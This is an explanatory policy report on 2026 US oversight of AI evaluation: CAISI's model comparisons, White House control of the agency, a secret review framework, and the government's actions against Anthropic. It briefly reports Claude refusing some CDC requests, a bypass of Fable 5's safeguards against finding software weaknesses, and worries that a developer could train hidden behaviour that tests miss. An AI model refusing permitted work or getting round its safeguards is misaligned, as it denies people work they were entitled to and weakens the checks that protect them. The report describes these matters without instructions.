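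CAISI measured capabilities using versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. It measured safety using GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus models with those safeguards on, as the public uses them. Both choices are sensible, since GLM-5.2 has no such outer safeguards when people run it themselves. But together the tests show the American models at their most capable and at their safest, even though no single version is both.

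On a test of building attacks against the Chrome browser's code engine, Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available targets and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 captured 21%. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was behind. It did not emphasise that the same result also means the American model could do more harm in the wrong hands. GLM-5.2 is still worrying in a different way, because Anthropic can cut off a user who misuses its model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 after people have downloaded it.

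### Eight months, seven months, four months or 2.7%

If CAISI had exaggerated the American lead, its estimate should be larger than those of researchers outside government. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to that average.

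The gap appears smaller in Epoch AI's newer figures. In its data up to May, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The comparison is not strictly between countries, because it includes open-weight models from anywhere and leaves out closed Chinese models. But Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored between GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index. Both of those models are from November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

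Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at only 2.7% in 2026. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by that margin in March. The points come from a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

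| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Caixin Global, on Stanford's AI Index | Two models on one leaderboard, March 2026 | 2.7% |

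The American model's 2.7% lead, about 40 points, is misleading as a percentage because the leaderboard's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change nothing about the models, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. On this kind of scale, a 40-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. People asking everyday questions may notice little difference between two models, even if one is much better at hard programming tasks.

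The estimates in months also depend on the tests. Epoch relies mostly on public benchmarks, where developers may have trained on similar questions. CAISI includes private tests and gives more weight to long tasks in software and cybersecurity. Its July assessment dropped the test of abstract reasoning, an area where V4 Pro had done badly, so part of the apparent improvement from eight months to six may come from that change.

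CAISI's figure is at the high end of recent estimates, but an honest evaluator could have reached it. The independent figures are good evidence against large-scale manipulation of the scores. They cannot rule out a bias of a month or two, because reasonable methods differ by more than that. They also don't test for bias in the choice of which countries' models to examine.

### Chinese warnings about American AI

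China's government has issued warnings of its own. On 8 July 2026 the industry ministry warned through its cybersecurity database that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contained a "security backdoor". The ministry claimed that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send a user's region and identity markers to remote servers without consent. It advised organisations to uninstall those versions or upgrade to one without the alleged backdoor, and to watch for unauthorised data transfers. TMTPost's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* carries the warning in Chinese.

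The warning had a factual basis. Engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that Claude Code checked for Chinese time zones and certain network characteristics. Anthropic denied that the program contained malicious spyware but acknowledged some of the functions, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Warns Users of 'Security Backdoor Vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the company also said it had never authorised people in China to use the tool. Anthropic bars Chinese users, but many get around this with proxy services, so the checks look like an attempt to detect them. Collecting such data in secret is still a legitimate privacy concern.

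"Backdoor" was too strong a word for the evidence, because it usually means a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or control it. The ministry's advice was more moderate, since it let people keep using the product after updating it. A ministry that wanted only to drive out an American competitor would probably have recommended deleting the product.

Chinese companies still stood to gain. Alibaba, whose engineers had analysed the code, banned its staff from using Claude Code and sells a rival tool called Qoder. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sells another called Trae. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese technology firms were rapidly turning to such local alternatives after the alert. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), a Global Times editorial published by the state newspaper People's Daily, argued that real security required independent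 control of the whole supply chain for hardware and software. Lutnick had similarly concluded from the DeepSeek report that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). His claim about Mythos agrees with the scores CAISI published in July and with the British institute's tests that spring. But the order of his warnings reflected the government's priorities more than the evidence. He listed first the threat to China's "political security", which he said came from hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation.

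## The US evaluator under White House direction in 2026

CAISI's published scores for Chinese models roughly match those of outside researchers, which is good evidence against crude manipulation. But during 2026 the Trump administration replaced CAISI's leaders, reportedly told it to stop publishing, and drew its staff closer to the White House. Official documents and named officials confirm some of these events, but accounts of the others come from journalists' unnamed sources and are weakest on why the events happened.

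### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it picked Chris Fall instead, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quoted a department spokesman who praised Fall's scientific leadership. An unnamed department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

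Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell's sources said he was still in onboarding. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. No public document gives this hostility as the reason for his removal, but the department offered no other reason.

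A reasonable objection to Burns's appointment was that he had just left Anthropic and would have a conflict of interest, since CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. But the department knew where he had worked when it chose him. A past job at an AI company also did not disqualify everyone, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety.

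If the reports are right, Burns lost the post because of where he used to work. The 2025 dismissals at the National Intelligence Council and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, followed findings that the president or his officials disliked. Burns had published no findings at CAISI, so staff could learn from his removal which associations were risky, but not which test results were.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had announced Fall in April as CAISI's "next Director" without mentioning a time limit. His departure is weaker evidence of interference than Burns's, because the department confirmed that he resigned and a short-term appointment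 would explain his leaving.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI while keeping that job. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November. The Commerce Secretary fills the post without a Senate vote, so Republican senators could not block a candidate as they could Trump's first choice to replace the labor statistics commissioner he had dismissed.

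### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June, between Fall's appointment and his resignation, Trump signed an order that gave much of the government's work on frontier models to other agencies. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) carries the text of Executive Order 14409. It gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing process: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian ones. The process has four steps:

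1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

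The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release, so the government may have a model for more than 30 days before ordinary customers see it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The White House stressed in a social media post, quoted by PBS, that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how the NSA would decide which models qualified.

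Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies alike. Suppose the threshold is 60% of the hacking tasks and a model is not reviewed. The public cannot tell whether the model scored 55%, or scored 65% and was exempted because its developer had allies in the administration.

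The threshold also depends only on hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, also noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money, and would miss important models if their developers declined to take part.

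The order does not name CAISI and requires the lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Yet CAISI already had agreements to test models from five American companies. When the Commerce Department announced the three newest agreements in May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, according to Transformer, the department removed a section of its website about those agreements without explaining why.

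The NSA has plenty of cybersecurity expertise, so giving it a leading role was reasonable. CISA was in a worse position because the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

### The reported order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

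The reported reason was national security, as officials were increasingly concerned that advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The *Journal*'s sources also described a struggle over authority. The *Journal* called the executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Even if the security argument was sound, it would have been useful to an official who wanted to sideline CAISI.

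A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Nobody has published a written version of the instruction.

CAISI's later actions suggest that the halt was real but incomplete. It published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and later that month it and the British institute released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. By November, the Associated Press reported, it had stopped publishing its research. Both assessments were of Chinese models, so either the halt never covered such models or somebody allowed exceptions for them.

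Security is a good reason to withhold attack details but a weaker one to withhold everything. CAISI's earlier reports consisted mostly of scores and comparisons, and the British institute kept publishing results on the most capable American models throughout 2026.

A halt also changes what readers can conclude from silence. In the first section's example, an honest evaluator's silence lowered the chance that a product was unsafe from 30% to 5%. If the evaluator has stopped publishing, its silence carries no information and the chance stays at 30%. Readers who do not know about the halt may still find the silence reassuring.

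### A Republican letter and a Democratic one

The first objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president. On 30 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter.

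Budd argued that published findings help outside researchers and AI companies improve their own tests. He also pointed to CAISI's published warnings about DeepSeek. The signed copy of his letter (Budd, 2026) went to Bessent, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff and the head of the NSA, among others. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 17 days later, though no public evidence links the letter to the assessment.

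Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a more critical letter on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the specific reasons for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of information about testing agreements and the block on publication, and requested answers by 1 September. Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both directors, which goes further than the public evidence about Fall.

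Khanna, unlike Budd, also asked whether CAISI would test how often future Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. CAISI had published scores for this in 2025, but according to press reports that Khanna cited, its latest assessments no longer included them.

This omission removed from public view a category of findings that the government had specifically asked for. Simple bias against China does not explain it, because an agency that wanted to make Chinese products look bad would have kept the scores. CAISI may have lacked the staff to run the tests or considered hacking ability more urgent, or officials may have wanted to avoid annoying Beijing. The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

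The two letters show that publication had support in both parties, but both letters relied heavily on the value of warnings about China. Budd's main example was DeepSeek, and three of Khanna's four questions were about Chinese models. It is less clear how many members of either party would defend CAISI if it published an embarrassing result about a large American company.

### A framework that the public cannot read

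The 60-day deadline in Trump's order fell on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but that smaller AI companies were unhappy that they could not see the rules.

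The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, which sets out how developers deal with the government. The White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

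That month more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework, as Semafor reported. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, according to the copy of the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the two groups that led the effort.

In mid-September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few types of record, including the text of the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the process. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI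 Testing Framework* that the government declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement reached in September.

The refusal letter of 30 October came with a list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that the government was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) described the list's contents.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
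|---|---|---|
| Finished framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

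The government's case is strongest for the messages. Thieves would know where to look for a powerful hacking model if they had a list of the organisations that hold it before its release, and the government had compiled its list from companies' confidential customer records.

The government's case for withholding the framework is harder to judge. The national security exemption covers only classified information, but the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or part of it may have been secret from the start. Either way, several companies that the framework covers had commented on a draft, while their customers and smaller competitors could not read it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

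Officials began clearing trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern such decisions. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a company, so officials could use clearance to reward their friends, though nothing in the list suggests that they did.

These records do not establish Protect Democracy's claim that the government also chooses which companies may release models, and the order rules out mandatory approval. But the Commerce Department had separately forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model in June, which might make developers hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

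### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. The report, summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relied on an unnamed White House official, who said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

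A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI. That would have been around April, when Burns lost the directorship, and about two months before the reported publication halt. If so, the October plan made existing White House involvement in CAISI more visible.

By then the agency had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence," the president's preferred term for all AI. The name is better evidence of how officials want to present the agency than of how its scientists score models.

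In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, two former government officials said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

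The evidence for closer White House involvement is fairly strong, although all of it comes from unnamed sources. The Information's sources worked in the White House and the Commerce Department, while the Associated Press relied on former officials who were worried about their old colleagues. These groups have such different interests that they are unlikely to have invented the same change.

An informal arrangement can be harder to hold to account than an official transfer. On paper, CAISI's staff still answer to Raman and, through NIST, to the Commerce Secretary. If a White House official asked them to delay a report or soften a sentence, no organisational chart would show that the official had any authority over the report. Under the State Department's written rules for travel warnings, by contrast, outsiders at least know which offices must approve a draft.

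### Influence and money

Some people thought the move could help CAISI, because it was small and nobody had to listen to it. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, but according to Transformer, its results had little effect on the decision, which people close to the president were fighting over. An evaluator whose leaders work near those people might at least get its findings read.

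The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put it at about $15 million for 2026, counting half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged politicians to give CAISI more money and support. In November, about seven months after Lutnick's reported invitation to the White House officials, the Associated Press still gave the annual budget as $10 million, so the promised benefit had not yet appeared there.

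Britain offers some support for the optimistic view, since its AI Security Institute continues to publish even though the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. But Cairncross, one of the two officials due to supervise the senior staff of CAISI, was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing.

### Has anyone altered a finding?

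Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. There is considerable evidence of muting, including the reported halt, the missing scores on Chinese propaganda and the private results on American models. As of early December 2026, there was no comparable evidence of alteration, such as a leaked draft showing a changed score or an email like the one in which intelligence analysts were asked to rewrite their assessment of Venezuela.

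Some evidence points the other way. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was testing models as it always had. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, published after the reported halt, found that the Chinese model strongly resisted hijacking. According to Mitchell in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This judgement favoured a company that the administration had been punishing, but it is weaker evidence than a published report because Anthropic had a commercial interest in repeating it. The department also lifted its restrictions after about two weeks, so a good result may have suited officials by then.

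Control over an evaluator does not prove that its results are biased. White House officials may supervise CAISI closely without changing any result. Staff could also soften their work without being ordered to, as some critics believe intelligence analysts did before the Iraq war. They might do so if they expected Cairncross to read a report first.

The more CAISI publishes, the more the lack of evidence of altered findings should reassure outsiders. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has altered a finding, and that outsiders would discover 70% of alterations if they could read the reports and compare them with British or private tests. If they do so and find nothing, the chance falls to about 7% (0.06 ÷ 0.86). If the reports instead stay secret and outsiders would discover only 10% of alterations, mostly through leaks, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 18% (0.18 ÷ 0.98).

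## US government risk findings against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration twice declared an American company's AI a danger. Both times the company was Anthropic, with which the administration was openly in dispute. In March the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models so tightly that the company switched them off. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label, so the Defense Department had to explain its reasoning in court, whereas no Chinese developer has made CAISI defend its findings there.

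### What the label normally means

Congress created the supply chain risk label in 2010 because it feared that a global supply chain left military computer systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one that controls weapons. The department's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The label bars a supplier from providing technology for such systems, directly or through another contractor. It had typically applied to opponents such as China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

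Before using the label, the defense secretary must conclude in writing that it is necessary and that milder measures would not work, and must tell Congress which ones the department considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. A separate 2018 law gives the secretary a similar power, but its definition does not require the suspected saboteur to be an adversary. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic.

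### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes 18 months of vetting, after which Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance, and a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms of use for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control.

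In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. The department replied that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools within the law.

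On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

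Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed the ban on contractors.

### A four-page risk assessment

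The formal designation followed on 3 March. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written the day before. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, so the official who judged the risk was a party to the dispute. He later said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments when the department reorganised, but the regulation still assigned them to the intelligence under secretary.

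The memorandum's main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, was wrong. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that a model does not change after the military installs it and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. To change Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department tests before approving it.

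The department's reasons then shifted. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings people cannot fully inspect, so the only remaining difference was trust. According to the memorandum, the danger had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

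### The administration's case

The administration's case rests on what a military can demand of a supplier it depends on. Thayer (2026) wrote in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vital supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had supported the government in court.

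As examples, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to the two bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a contractor, and that in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The department also argued that a company with strong moral views might train a future model to act on them in ways that tests would miss. The two House chairmen made a similar argument about Chinese models. The department's lawyers said that ending its own contract would not solve the problem, because other contractors might still build Claude into products they sold to the military. Because the United States was at war with Iran, the department thought it should not have to wait for a failure.

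Some of these examples are weak. The disease agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had confirmed before the government applied the label that the company did not object to the operation. The argument about hidden training is sounder, since testing cannot rule out such training, but that argument applies to every AI developer.

The strongest part of the government's case is that a supplier that sets its own limits on use may be less useful in an emergency. That is a different risk from sabotage, and a good reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic accepted that the government could do so and had offered to help with the switch.

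### Two courts, two answers

Because courts review the two laws differently, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the label under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department reviewed that label in early June and kept it.

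On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, given the company no chance to respond, and applied a law about covert sabotage to an open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

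The appeals court reached the opposite result on the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes them as holding that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. They attributed the label to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Both judges in the majority were Trump appointees. At the hearing in May, they had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk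 Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The label under the 2018 law still stands, although Lin has ruled the one under the older law illegal.

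### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary reviews of such models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend their export and bar all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

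The stated concern was that foreign intelligence services or criminals could use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic said officials believed there was a way to bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses for attackers. The company agreed that the bypass existed but said the bypass had revealed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find.

The technical finding came from Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on the day of the order that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter they interviewed, said that security experts inside the government were also alarmed, but that officials had released few specifics. Lutnick's department issued the order, but it is unclear which agency, if any, repeated Amazon's test.

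CAISI's reported test of an Anthropic model days earlier had little effect on the decision. If Anthropic's account of the result is right, the government's own evaluator was less worried than the officials who issued the order. The officials' concern could still be justified, since a strong safeguard can have one serious flaw.

The department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, but it is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic agreed to in return. A requirement to close the bypass would suggest that safety was the main concern, while a concession on military contracts would suggest that the order had been a bargaining tool.

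### A safety concern or retaliation?

The two explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | If the concern was real | If it was retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Officials restrict similar models too | Officials restrict only Anthropic |
| Timing | Action follows new evidence of danger | Action follows a quarrel |
| Reasons | Specific and stable | Vague or changing |
| Government use | Officials stop using the models | Officials keep using or seeking them |

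The March label mostly fits the right-hand column. The department had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute, and Hegseth announced his conclusion before Michael wrote the assessment. The main reason for the label changed within weeks. In April, while the dispute was still in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it.

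Some of this evidence has innocent explanations. Replacing software during a war takes time, which could explain why Hegseth gave the military six months to remove Claude if it was dangerous. Agencies that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems ran less risk than commanders who relied on Claude in combat. OpenAI and xAI did not get the label, but they had accepted the department's terms, so officials who were really worried about suppliers with their own limits would also have singled out Anthropic.

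Bargaining explains the label better than either fear of sabotage or a wish to punish criticism alone. Hegseth threatened to apply the label before Amodei publicly refused, and he set a deadline and tied the threat to a contract term. The posts of 27 February suggest that anger at the company's public stance then made the penalty harsher. Whether the motive was bargaining or anger, the label provides very little evidence about whether Claude is safe.

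The June directive is harder to classify. It followed a specific report from Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and so had little obvious reason to invent a problem. Anthropic agreed that the bypass was real. The restrictions ended within three weeks, whereas the Defense Department kept its label.

Other evidence points to unequal treatment. According to Ramkumar, cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report said other models could do similar things and the government had overreacted. He knew of no earlier case in which the government had made a leading AI company shut off a model. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5. The order came three months after the label and two months after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the CAISI directorship.

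On Ramkumar's account, officials may simply have acted on the only bypass anyone had brought to them. They could also have been sincerely worried and still have treated a company they disliked more harshly. By the reasoning in the first section, hostility makes officials more willing to issue a warning, so a modest risk that would prompt a phone call to a friendly company might prompt an order against Anthropic. Testing this would require Amazon's report and the results of the same attack on rival models.

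### What a court can check

Judges cannot easily decide whether a model is dangerous, but they can check how officials reached that conclusion. Judge Lin could see that the wrong official had written the assessment, that nobody had discussed milder measures, and that the reasons had changed. She could also compare the memorandum with what officials were telling Anthropic at the time. When questioned in court, the government gave up its central technical claim, an admission that an outside expert reviewing a finished report could not have forced.

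Court review still has large gaps. Judges defer to the government on national security, and the difference between the two rulings shows how much depends on the extent of that deference and on the wording of the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the Washington judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other threats. Review is also slow. Anthropic needed 17 days to get its first order against the March label, about as long as the June restrictions lasted, and almost six months to get a final ruling. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the label.

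The greatest difficulty is classified evidence. Except in an emergency, the government must normally show an American company the unclassified material behind such a finding before acting, but it can keep the classified part secret. A judge may read that part privately, without hearing the company's reply. In the San Francisco case, the government filed its whole record in public, so Anthropic could explain why it had no way to shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. If Michael's memorandum had been classified, the judge might have read its false claim about a shutdown and not heard Anthropic's reply.

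## The UK AI Security Institute and joint testing between governments

Unlike the American departments that acted against Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute cannot restrict a company's models or bar it from contracts. It cannot even demand to see a model. Yet in 2026 it published far more than CAISI did about the most capable American models, even though it also answers to ministers who want AI companies to invest.

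### An institute without a law behind it

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's. Developers show it unreleased models voluntarily and can stop doing so.

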